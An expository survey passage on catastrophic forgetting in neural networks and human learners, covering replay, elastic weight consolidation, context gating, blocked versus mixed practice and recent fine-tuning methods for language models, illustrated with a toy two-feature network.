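A buffer that is too small can also create misleading correlations. *Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning* (2023) warns that a network starts to learn them when the buffer holds only a small percentage of the training data. Suppose toys have 20 irrelevant features, each present or absent at random. With four stored toys, the chance that at least one of these features matches the correct answer every time is about 72%. With 20 stored toys, it is about 1 in 50,000.

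Keeping every old example does not guarantee that a network will remember earlier tasks either. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer that trains on all earlier data whenever a new task arrives. One part of each input contains the feature relevant to the task, and another contains random noise unrelated to the answer. The network can memorise this noise, and every task adds more of it. If the noise outweighs the relevant signal, accuracy on an early task falls from nearly perfect to about chance, even though the network is still training on that task.

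In Ding and colleagues' analysis, the contribution of a relevant feature grows with the cube of its strength, so a feature twice as strong contributes eight times as much. Tasks with similar relevant features also support one another. They therefore suggest teaching the tasks with the strongest features first. They tested the theory only on artificial data, but it describes a way irrelevant information can cause forgetting even when that information doesn't predict the answer.

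### Replay without stored examples

A network can also produce its own practice material. In 1995 Anthony Robins described a method he called pseudorehearsal, in which a program feeds random inputs to a copy of the old network, records its outputs, and trains the new network to keep giving those outputs. He showed that random inputs can work reasonably well for simple problems. For more complex data, the inputs need to resemble the old ones, so some systems train a second network to generate them. Van de Ven and colleagues note that this second network can be hard to train well, especially when it also has to learn in stages.

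Because the old network supplies the answers, this kind of replay also preserves its shortcomings. Suppose the toy network stops training on the first batch when the stripe weight has reached only 0.44. Without replay, it still sorts striped toys with blue feet correctly after learning the bright paint. If it must keep reproducing its old output of 0.44 for unpainted striped toys, the stripe weight cannot grow, and the paint weight has to make up the rest of the answer. The weights become (0.44, 0.28), and the network wrongly outputs −0.12 for the striped toy with blue feet. Replaying stored toys with their true answers would have brought the weights to (1, 0).

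### Replay between the hippocampus and the cortex

The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, gives replay a similar role in the brain. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences and later reactivates them, partly during sleep. This lets the cortex learn from them gradually, mixed with other experiences, and extract what the experiences have in common without overwriting older knowledge. Recordings of brain activity show patterns from earlier experiences recurring, and researchers believe this helps to stabilise new memories.

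Musca and Vallabha (2005), in *A non-Bayesian Account of the "Causal Reasoning" in Sobel, Tenenbaum & Gopnik*, used a pair of networks to model young children's memory. The procedure has three steps:

1. The first network learns the initial material.
2. Random inputs pass through the first network, and the second network learns the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs.
3. While the first network learns something new, the second one generates pairs that represent the old material, and the program mixes these into the training.

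The children in the original experiment saw a machine that only certain blocks could switch on. Blocks A and B switched it on together, and then A switched it on alone. An observer who remembers both events has little reason to think that B can switch on the machine.

A single unit with one weight per block shows how replay leads to this conclusion. After the first demonstration, each weight is 0.5. The second demonstration, in which A works alone, raises A's weight to 1 but leaves B's at 0.5. Replaying the first demonstration now gives a total of 1.5, which is too high, so both weights fall. Alternating between the two demonstrations eventually brings A's weight to 1 and B's to 0. Without replay, B's weight would stay at 0.5.

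Musca and Vallabha modeled three-and-a-half-year-olds with few generated pairs and four-and-a-half-year-olds with many, which reproduced most of the age differences. They suggest that younger children may reason less well in this task because new events interfere more with their memory of earlier ones. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers chose the number of generated pairs to fit each age group. Their networks also trained repeatedly on events that the children saw only once.

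Replay between the hippocampus and the cortex could also explain why preschoolers' memory for the recombined picture pairs recovered after two days, but a behavioural test alone cannot confirm this.

### Language models that generate their own replay

Language models are well suited to generated replay because they learn to produce text like their training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* by Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), a small model learned four tasks in turn, such as adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, learning each new task destroyed the model's ability to do the earlier ones. The researchers eliminated this forgetting by freezing a copy of the model before each new task, having the copy write examples of the old tasks, and mixing these into the training data.

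They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to write code in a language for designing computer chips. To generate replay material, they gave the model only the start-of-text marker, and it produced passages resembling scientific articles, stories and computer programs. During training, they penalised changes in the model's predictions for these passages. The model learned the new language and kept nearly all its accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge.

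Replaying text written for another model still reduced forgetting when changes in the trained model's predictions were penalised. But training the model to predict that text caused more forgetting than no replay at all, possibly because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text.

How well replay prevents forgetting also depends on the model's spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters that had trained on 100 billion tokens could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, however strongly the researchers weighted the replay. A model that had trained on far less text for its size could learn Spanish without this loss. Apart from the test with Llama, Marek and colleagues mostly used models with at most 46 million parameters.

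### Replay in practice in 2026

Developers often fine-tune a trained language model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting during fine-tuning. For example, the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the original training data for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, with new examples that the unmodified model had generated.

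Old material can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, mixed general web text back in while training small models on mathematics, code or instructions. Without this replay, the models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much specialised text to do as well. In models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when little of the specialised text had appeared in the first stage of training. When three quarters of it had appeared there, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

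Replaying a small amount of earlier material does not always prevent severe forgetting. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a reasoning model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions. After later training on answers without reasoning, the model lost 72.9 percentage points of its earlier performance. Replay reduced the loss to 39.6 points. A model that had trained on the solutions only once lost nothing in this test even without replay, so repeated practice had made the skill more fragile. Davidson and Mozer's image network, by contrast, forgot a question more slowly the more often it had practised it. Their network returned to each question after learning others, whereas the reasoning model repeated the same solutions.

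Forgetting can also occur when the set of training problems never changes. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that do better than the average for that problem more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the problem provides no training signal. The problems that affect the weights therefore change as the model improves, and those it has mastered can stop contributing to training.

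Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated the effect of this changing order. They trained new copies of the original models on successful solutions collected from reinforcement learning, either in the order the solutions had appeared or in shuffled order. To measure forgetting, they subtracted the model's final success rate on each problem from the best rate it had reached during training, then averaged the differences.

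The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. A model with 3 billion parameters learning to write code lost 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. Forgetting persisted when the researchers kept the problems on which every attempt had succeeded, so dropping mastered problems from training cannot be the whole explanation.

During reinforcement learning, a developer can replay a model's earlier solutions but cannot shuffle in ones it has not yet found. Shen and colleagues replayed earlier solutions, favouring problems that the model rarely solved, and this reduced forgetting in seven of eight comparisons. With replay, the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, lost 4.5 points on competition mathematics instead of 17.5, and its final accuracy was 41.3% instead of 34.4%. The exception was a set of number puzzles on which the model stopped improving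 early under ordinary training and so had little to forget. Replay still raised final accuracy on those puzzles from 31.8% to 58.6%.

### Blocked and interleaved practice

Replay makes training in separate stages more like training on a shuffled mixture, which is how standard networks learn best. Several experiments have found that people learn better from blocked practice, which covers one kind of material at a time, than from interleaved practice, which mixes the kinds together. If people forgot for the same reason as standard networks, they should learn better from interleaved practice.

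In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues taught people and neural networks two rules about trees, one for each of two gardens. The feature that mattered for one rule was irrelevant to the other. People who practised each rule for a long stretch did better on a later test that mixed the rules than people who had practised them mixed. Standard networks forgot the first rule when they were trained on one rule and then the other. They forgot less if they had learned how the trees varied before learning either rule.

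*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports a similar benefit with stories. Participants read 200 short stories and kept predicting what would happen next. The café named in the first sentence showed which of two patterns the events would follow, but participants weren't told this. Blocked practice helped people, although simple models that stored both patterns in the same place predicted that it would cause interference.

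Blocking, or showing one category at a time, does not always help people learn. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, build on an earlier experiment in which people sorted items into two categories. When one feature determined the category, people learned better with blocking, by 0.47 standard deviations. When they had to combine two features, they learned better with mixed practice, by 0.33 standard deviations.

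Russin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways the same network can learn. In-weight learning is the usual process of changing the weights in response to errors. During in-context learning, the weights stay the same, and the network works out a rule from the examples in its current input and applies it to the next item. A language model does this when a user shows it a few examples of a new task. Russin and colleagues compare in-context learning to working memory in people.

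The researchers tested the idea with lines that varied in length and angle. Networks that could learn only by changing their weights did better with mixed practice, whether one feature or two determined the category, because in blocked practice learning the second category overwrote the first. The researchers then trained networks on many one-feature sorting tasks until they could solve new ones in context. These networks did better with blocked practice when one feature determined the category. When two features mattered, they made more errors, the errors changed the weights, and mixed practice was better again.

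The networks learned better from blocked examples because the researchers had presented the practice tasks in blocks. But two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also did better with blocked examples without any special training, in a related task where a coloured animal's position on a grid depended on its colour and species. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports that 47 of 58 people could place new combinations after blocked practice, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice.

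A network that quickly finds the rule through in-context learning makes few errors, so its weights change little and it remembers less once the examples are gone. When the researchers made in-context learning harder, the networks learned more slowly but remembered more without the examples. People show a similar pattern when they learn with a heavy load on working memory. A child's success during a lesson is therefore a poor guide to whether the child will still know the rule after another lesson.

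These studies also define blocks differently. Flesch and colleagues gave each of two rules its own block, while in the sorting experiment each block contained one of two categories under the same rule. Practicing one rule at a time lets a learner concentrate on the relevant feature, but studying one category at a time can make it harder to see how the categories differ. A teacher can't conclude from either result that blocking is generally better.

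### Rules with exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of the material affects learning a rule that has exceptions. They had 207 adults sort eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs. The other two were exceptions, and participants had to use the other features as well to recognise them.

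Everyone practised for five blocks of 48 trials and saw each bug equally often overall. In one group, the share of exceptions rose from none in the first block to half in the last. In another it fell from half to none, and in the third it stayed at a quarter. Everyone then took a test without feedback. For each person, a matching network trained on the same sequence.

Rubruck and colleagues inferred each learner's strategy from their answers. The table shows the percentage of learners who used each strategy at test.

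| Order of practice | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions phased in | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Mixed throughout | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions phased out | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The last order looks like overwriting because learners had the exceptions and then lost them. Only 65.5% of the people in that group who used both the rule and the exceptions in one block still did so in the next, compared with 94.8% of those who were introduced to the exceptions gradually. Use of the rule alone rose from 1.4% in the first block to 36.1% in the fourth. At test, people in this group did worse than the mixed group on the exceptions but no worse on the ordinary bugs, so general tiredness or confusion cannot explain the loss.

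As the exceptions disappeared, the features that identified them became irrelevant to nearly every answer, and learners stopped practising the exceptions they needed to remember. When exceptions were phased in instead, ordinary bugs still made up half of the last block, so learners kept practising the rule, a form of replay, while they learned the exceptions.

Rubruck and colleagues also gave every network one more block of 48 mixed trials, after which the networks whose exceptions had been phased out caught up with the mixed group. In the original mixed training, networks typically needed 144 trials to get more than 60% of the exceptions right, though they were also learning the rule at the same time. The quick recovery suggests that some trace of the exceptions had survived. The human participants took the test without an extra block, so it is unknown whether they would have recovered as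 quickly.

The benefit of phasing in exceptions persisted after the networks' extra block. Rubruck and colleagues attribute it to learners first reducing a task to one feature and then having trouble noticing the others. Gradually adding exceptions brings those features back into use. In a second experiment, with 1,027 adults, some people first practised a different task in which only one feature mattered, and others practised one that required two. Phasing in exceptions helped more in the first group, whose practice had taught them to ignore features. It raised the share who used both the rule and the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% in that group, and from 51.4% to 73.4% in the second.

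Children may not benefit as adults do from learning a rule before its exceptions. Song, Printzlau and colleagues (2026), in *Category learning in adults but not children benefits from delayed introduction*, taught a rule with exceptions to adults and to children aged seven to nine. The exceptions appeared either from the start or only after many repetitions of items that fitted the rule. Adults learned the exceptions better when they came late. The children as a group did not, and only the older ones showed the same benefit as adults.

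Song and colleagues suggest that the parts of the hippocampus that keep similar items apart mature later than those that extract what items have in common. A young child might therefore learn the rule readily but store exceptions too similarly to ordinary cases. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes and covers only how well the children learned the exceptions. A retest on the ordinary items would help show whether late exceptions also weaken a young child's knowledge of the rule.

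## Reducing forgetting by protecting weights and separating contexts

Replay and gradual schedules preserve an old rule by giving the learner more practice at it. A network can also keep a rule without more practice if later training either protects the weights the rule depends on or mainly changes other weights.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, the founding method of weight protection, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They took the idea from studies of mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow larger, and they stay enlarged while the mouse learns other things. When researchers selectively erased these connections, the mice lost the skill.

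In the artificial version, the program records the value wᵢ* of every weight when task A ends and estimates how much task A depends on it. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L_B + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_B is the error on task B, λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ is the estimated importance of weight i. Each term of the sum acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer.

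The importance Fᵢ is the Fisher information. Near the end of training on A, it measures how sharply the error on A would rise if the weight moved, and a program can calculate it from ordinary gradients. The penalty follows from Bayes' rule, by which training on B should look for weights that fit B's data and are still probable given A's. The exact probabilities are too complex to calculate, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated them with one bell curve per weight, centred on wᵢ* and narrower when Fᵢ is larger.

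They tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Plain training on a second and third task steadily erased what the network had learned from the first. Protecting all weights equally slowed the forgetting, but the network then could not learn the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned and retained all three. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the benefit on scrambled and rotated digits in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, though the method slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

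A harder test used ten Atari video games, which the network played in long alternating stretches. Each game was worth up to one point, with a full point for human-level play. With plain training the total never reached one, so the network in effect never retained more than one game. With the penalty it learned several. These scores were not due to the penalty alone, because the system also had a short-term store of recent play for each game and a few parameters reserved for each.

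### The penalty in the two-feature network

For the network that sorts painted toys, Fᵢ is the average of xᵢ² over the toys in the earlier task. The unpainted toys in the first batch have x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = 0, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. The penalty therefore holds the stripe weight at 1 and leaves the paint weight free to change.

If bright paint then matches the answer in the second batch, weight decay alone would pull the weights from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4). With the penalty at λ = 1, they settle at about (0.996, 0.002), and the network still sorts a striped toy with blue feet correctly. Because the decay is weak, a weak penalty is enough to counter it, and even λ = 0.01 would keep the output for that toy at about 0.47.

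The penalty is harmful if the first task ends too early, because it keeps a half-learned stripe weight from growing, just as replaying the network's own old outputs did. The rule survives the bright paint only if the stripe weight has already passed 0.5, compared with 0.375 without the penalty.

The penalty also does harm if the paint was there from the start. A network that learned from brightly painted toys has the weights (0.2, 0.4), with F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 4, so the penalty protects the paint weight more strongly than the stripe weight. If the next batch has equally strong paint but in random colours, plain training would move the weights to (1, 0). With the penalty, the output for a striped toy with blue feet ends at (1 − 0.6λ)/(1 + λ), which has the wrong sign whenever λ exceeds about 1.7.

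| Earlier learning | Second batch | Striped toy, blue feet: no penalty | Striped toy, blue feet: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fully learned | Bright paint matches the answer, weight decay | −0.60 | 0.99 (λ = 1) |
| Rule learned to 0.44 | Bright paint matches the answer, no decay | 0.10 | −0.12 (any λ) |
| Bright paint from the start | Paint at random, no decay | 1.00 | −0.28 (λ = 4) |

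The mistake in the last row persists because the penalty treats each weight separately. The weights (1, 0) sort the original painted toys just as well as (0.2, 0.4), because the gain of 0.8 in the stripe weight makes up for the loss of 0.4 in the paint weight. A penalty that took pairs of weights into account would let the network make this change without penalty. But a network with a million weights has about half a trillion pairs, so a penalty that covers them all is impractical.

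Lesort expects the same problem in general, because weights that use spurious features also count as important under Fisher information. He did not test this, but Lee, Jung and Moon provide some support. They found that methods designed to prevent forgetting preserved an early bias.

### Giving each task its own context

Another way to limit damage is to reduce the overlap between old and new material. In the worked example of the overlap formula, toy A has stripes and a tail and is good, while toy B has a tail and spots and is bad. Learning B lowered the output for A from 1 to 0.25. Now add two inputs that signal the context, such as the room in which each toy appears, and give them a strength of 2:

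x_A = (1, 1, 0, 2, 0), target +1

x_B = (0, 1, 1, 0, 2), target −1

The toys still share only the tail, so their dot product remains 1, but the sum of squares for each toy rises from 2 to 6. After training on A, the output for B is 1/6, and the error on B is −7/6. Learning B therefore changes the output for A by −7/6 × 1/6, or −0.19, which leaves it at 0.81.

Stronger context inputs protect the old answer better, but they make it harder for the network to apply what it has learned in one context to another. The last column of the table shows the output for toy A in the other room before the network has learned anything there.

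| Strength of the context inputs | Output for A after learning B | Output for A in the other room, before learning B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The protection also depends on testing in the right context. With a strength of 2, the network that has learned both toys gives 0.81 for A in A's room, 0.14 with no context, and −0.64 in B's room. An experimenter who tested A in B's room might conclude that the network had lost the answer, although moving the toy back would restore it.

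The context inputs must also change when the task does. If nobody signals the change, A's context input stays on while the network learns B. The two toys then share the context as well as the tail, which makes their dot product 5 and lowers the output for A to −0.53. An unchanging context causes more forgetting than no context, just as giving both toys a hat did. In Darby and Sloutsky's game with Pooh and Mickey, adults also forgot more when the background colour stayed the same, but five-year-olds did not.

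### Switching units on and off

Gating separates tasks more completely by using a task signal to switch hidden units on and off. In many networks, a hidden unit outputs its total input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The task signal can switch such a unit off by adding a large negative number to its input. While the unit is off, it doesn't affect the network's answer, and training doesn't change its weights. Learning task B therefore cannot change the weights of units that only task A uses.

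*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* tested this on images of a blurred spot. The answer depended on the spot's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other, so the feature that mattered in one task was irrelevant in the other. Two extra inputs to the network always indicated the current task.

Even with these inputs, a plain network that learned one task after the other forgot the first and applied the second task's boundary to both. Within a long block, the task signal never varies and the network can solve the task without it, so training does not push the network to form gates. When the tasks were mixed, the signal was useful, and about 20% of the hidden units came to respond to the relevant feature of one task only.

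The researchers then set the connections from the task inputs by hand, so that each hidden unit received positive input in one task and negative input in the other, and the network no longer forgot. Finally, they had the network learn this gating itself by adding a Hebbian step after each ordinary training step. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together. Here it strengthened each task input's connections to the hidden units that carried the relevant feature and weakened its connections to those that carried the irrelevant one. Accuracy on the first task stayed at its maximum after training on the second. The method needs a careful balance between the two kinds of step, and some forgetting returned when the training blocks were longer.

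To reproduce people's advantage from blocked practice, the researchers also made the task signal "sluggish", so that part of it carried over from earlier trials. If half the signal carries over, the signal on the first trial after a long block is half old and half new, on the next trial it is a quarter old, and so on. Such blends occur constantly in randomly mixed practice but rarely in blocked practice. The irrelevant feature influenced the altered network's answers more after mixed practice than after blocked practice, as it had for people who sorted trees for two gardens.

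A task signal does not always reduce forgetting. Zhang and colleagues' gated network, which used task information as a filter, remembered old tasks better than a plain network. A version that instead added the selected task information to its other features scored 50.2% on the original tasks, worse than the plain network. All the networks remembered more when the first stage contained six tasks instead of three, and with six tasks the gated ones forgot almost nothing.

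These networks always received a correct task signal, but a learner outside the laboratory often has to notice for itself that the task has changed. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari system detected changes by keeping a statistical model of what each game looked like and adding a new model whenever that explained the recent images better. Telling the system which game it was playing raised its total score only modestly. But video games look very different from one another. Hats added to toys are a much weaker sign that anything has changed, and so were the new plants that led many of the adults in Holton and colleagues' study to abandon their first rule.

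### Names for features

A word can also direct a learner to one feature among several. In the card-sorting task, three-year-olds who named the relevant feature switched rules more often than those who did not. Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues asked whether names also help people find a rule in the first place, in *Nameability Supports Rule-based Category Learning in Children and Adults*.

Ninety-seven children aged four to six and 90 adults saw discs made of three colours, described as snacks, and were asked which of two aliens would like to eat each one. The colour in the upper right always gave the right answer, while relying on either of the other two gave the right answer 75% of the time. Half the participants saw colours that are easy to name, such as red and brown, and the rest saw colours that are hard to name, such as mauve and chartreuse. In an earlier survey, over 80% of people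 had given each of the easy colours the same name, compared with under 10% for each of the difficult ones. The colours in one set were about as easy to tell apart by eye as those in the other.

Adults and children both learned the rule better with colours that were easy to name. In the last block of training, the advantage was 1.06 standard deviations for adults and 0.57 for children. Among children who saw the difficult colours, those who knew more of the names learned better. This is weaker evidence, because children with larger vocabularies may also be better learners in other ways.

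Zettersten and colleagues suggest that a name gives the learner a compact hypothesis to test, such as "red ones go to this alien". A child who can say "stripes" to herself might also keep that rule when hats are added to the toys, as a network with a task signal does. This is conjecture, because the experiment measured how well people learned a rule, not whether they kept it after learning something else.

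### Training language models on their own answers

Developers update language models with new skills and facts, usually without access to all the original training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, a model learns to imitate answers from another source. In on-policy training, the model produces the answers itself, and training adjusts how likely it is to produce them again. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy.

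In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method they tried dozens of settings and measured performance on the new task and on unrelated older ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but substantially weakened older abilities, especially after training on mathematics.

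To find out why, they used a small network that had learned to sort clothing and to label digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit. They trained the network further on digits alone and then tested it on the clothing. Forgetting followed the KL divergence, a measure of how far the network's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones:

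KL = Σ p_old · ln(p_old / p_new)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The invented numbers below show how two networks can be equally accurate and still differ greatly on this measure.

| Answer to an image of a 4 | Before | After rewards for any even digit | After imitating the label "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 60% | 72% | 2% |
| "2" | 20% | 24% | 94% |
| An odd digit | 20% | 4% | 4% |
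| KL divergence | – | 0.18 | 2.05 |

Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the network already tends to give, whereas supervised labels may require answers it rarely gave before. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that minimized this divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

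Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which developers often lack. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) replaced the score with a worked example. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the question and the example. Another copy, the student, is given only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's next-word choices towards the teacher's. On a set of tool-use problems, the model solved 42% without an example and all of them with one, so it could serve as its own teacher.

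With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters learned in turn to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, and it kept each skill. Under supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved to the next. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%.

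Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It also worked poorly in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which shares authors with that study, tested a related method on programming problems. It reports that the method balanced learning and forgetting better than a standard form of reinforcement learning did.

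### How much depends on the learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach dispute that a model must learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. They point out that researchers usually choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. The 2026 self-distillation study chose its settings this way. In a repeat of its tool-use test, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 point less on the new task but kept 9.3 points more of the model's older abilities.

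Joshi and colleagues then chose settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change in nine older abilities, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss of older abilities | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss of older abilities |
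|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation on the first two tasks and worse on the third. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. For science, choosing the supervised settings by performance on the new task alone would have increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1 points. The tool-use figures are less reliable because the same 97 test problems were used both to choose the settings and to report the result.

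Most of the loss was in tasks that required the models to write something, such as a program or a response in a set format. Scores on multiple-choice questions remained fairly stable. Some of the lost ability may therefore have been inaccessible rather than erased, and Joshi and colleagues propose testing the same abilities in both formats. They also looked for a way to detect severe forgetting without testing old abilities, but neither the size of the weight changes nor the error on the new task distinguished the runs where it occurred. Testing three of the nine older abilities led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine.

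Their result fits the link between forgetting and KL divergence if a lower learning rate also keeps a model's answers close to its original ones. It conflicts with the stronger claim that a model has to train on its own answers.

### Restricting which weights can change

Researchers can also limit forgetting in language models by confining new learning to a small part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model of 1.3 billion parameters in which one layer looks up information in a million memory slots. Each of the layer's four lookup heads uses only 32 slots per token. To teach the model a new fact, they updated the 500 slots whose use is most specific to that fact and froze everything else.

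The program scores each slot by its share of use on the new material, multiplied by

log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

where N is the number of sample batches of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 sample batches, a slot that accounts for 5% of use but appears in every batch scores 0, because log 1 is 0. A slot that accounts for 1% of use and appears in only ten batches scores about 0.045. The method therefore spares slots with a general purpose, such as those that help with grammar.

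The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and tested it on a different set of questions. Updating all the weights reduced its score on that set by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. The sparse method reduced it by 11%, and the model learned at least as much new material. The methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, but the model also forgot less with the sparse method when all of them used the same one. The sparse method needs no signal that the task has changed, because it selects the slots afresh for every batch. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and also reports little forgetting.

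Selective updates also help a program that sorts images into a tree of concepts, described in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (Barari, Kim and MacLellan, 2025). For each image, the program changes only the concepts along one path through the tree. Once training no longer included a digit, the program's accuracy on that digit declined gradually, while that of standard networks fell almost to zero.

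The lowest losses among the 2026 results come from Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*. Their method, Subspace Tuning, protects directions of change instead of individual weights. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. A standard calculation splits W into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly W connects them. The method protects the strongest 99% of these pairs. If the columns of U and V hold the protected output and input directions, it replaces each planned change ΔW with

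(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

The two factors remove every part of the change that would alter the response to a protected input direction or add output along a protected output direction.

The filter has to be applied after the optimiser has calculated the weight update, because common optimisers rescale the step for each weight, which can push a filtered gradient back into protected directions. In a test on a small model, plain fine-tuning raised the error on ordinary sentences by 13.0. Filtering the gradient reduced the rise to 0.72, and filtering the final step reduced it to 0.13.

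Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on worked solutions to science problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 30 to 40 points. With Subspace Tuning, models with 8 billion or more parameters stayed within about 1% of their original level and learned the new task better. In other tests, recalculating the protected directions every ten steps helped the models learn new material but lowered their scores on older abilities by another three to five points on average. Joshi and colleagues' findings suggest that a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the loss under supervised fine-tuning, so Subspace Tuning's advantage over a well-tuned version of that method could be smaller.

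Examples that the model generates itself can also help protect old behaviour. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) use a frozen copy of the model to generate new questions based on a few old ones, and record the copy's answers. Their method then shrinks any weight change that conflicts with those answers. Across five language models, this preserved more old behaviour than using the same material for replay. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying model-generated examples can protect even abilities that the examples do not cover.

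### New tasks or misleading features

Most of these experiments tested whether a learner keeps an old skill while acquiring a new one. Few tested the effect of adding a feature that is irrelevant to the answer or matches it by chance.

| Method | New material in the experiments | Irrelevant or spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Scrambled digits, video games | Not tested in the original work |
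| Gating with a Hebbian step | A second rule for the same images | Irrelevant features, but no spurious ones |
| Names for features | One new rule, with no retest of an older one | Two colours that matched the answer 75% of the time |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, science, tool use, a robot task | Not tested in the main comparison |
| Sparse memory | Trivia facts, documents | Not tested |
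| Self-distillation | Science, tool use, medicine, recent events | Not tested directly, but models picked up spurious phrases |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate | Science, tool use, bar exam questions | Not tested |
| Subspace Tuning | Science, finance, medicine, pathology, tool use | Not tested directly, but it reduced invented references |

The spurious phrases arose because the teacher in self-distillation is given a worked example and may begin its answer with words such as "Based on the text". The student sometimes learned to write this even when there was no text. Excluding the first few words of each answer from training largely solved the problem, though Shenfeld and colleagues consider this a stopgap. Chavan and colleagues found that a reasoning model trained by self-distillation on medical questions sometimes referred to a "reference solution" it had not been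 given. Subspace Tuning made this much less common. In both cases the model had learned phrasing that fit the teacher's input but not its own, which is different from losing a rule to a competing feature.

Such a loss can occur even when the KL divergence on the new task is low. When weight decay moves the toy network's weights from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4), the network's answers to the brightly painted toys don't change, so the divergence measured on those toys stays close to zero. But it starts to sort striped toys with blue feet wrongly. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation would resist this change, because the penalty depends on the weights and not on the answers to the new toys.
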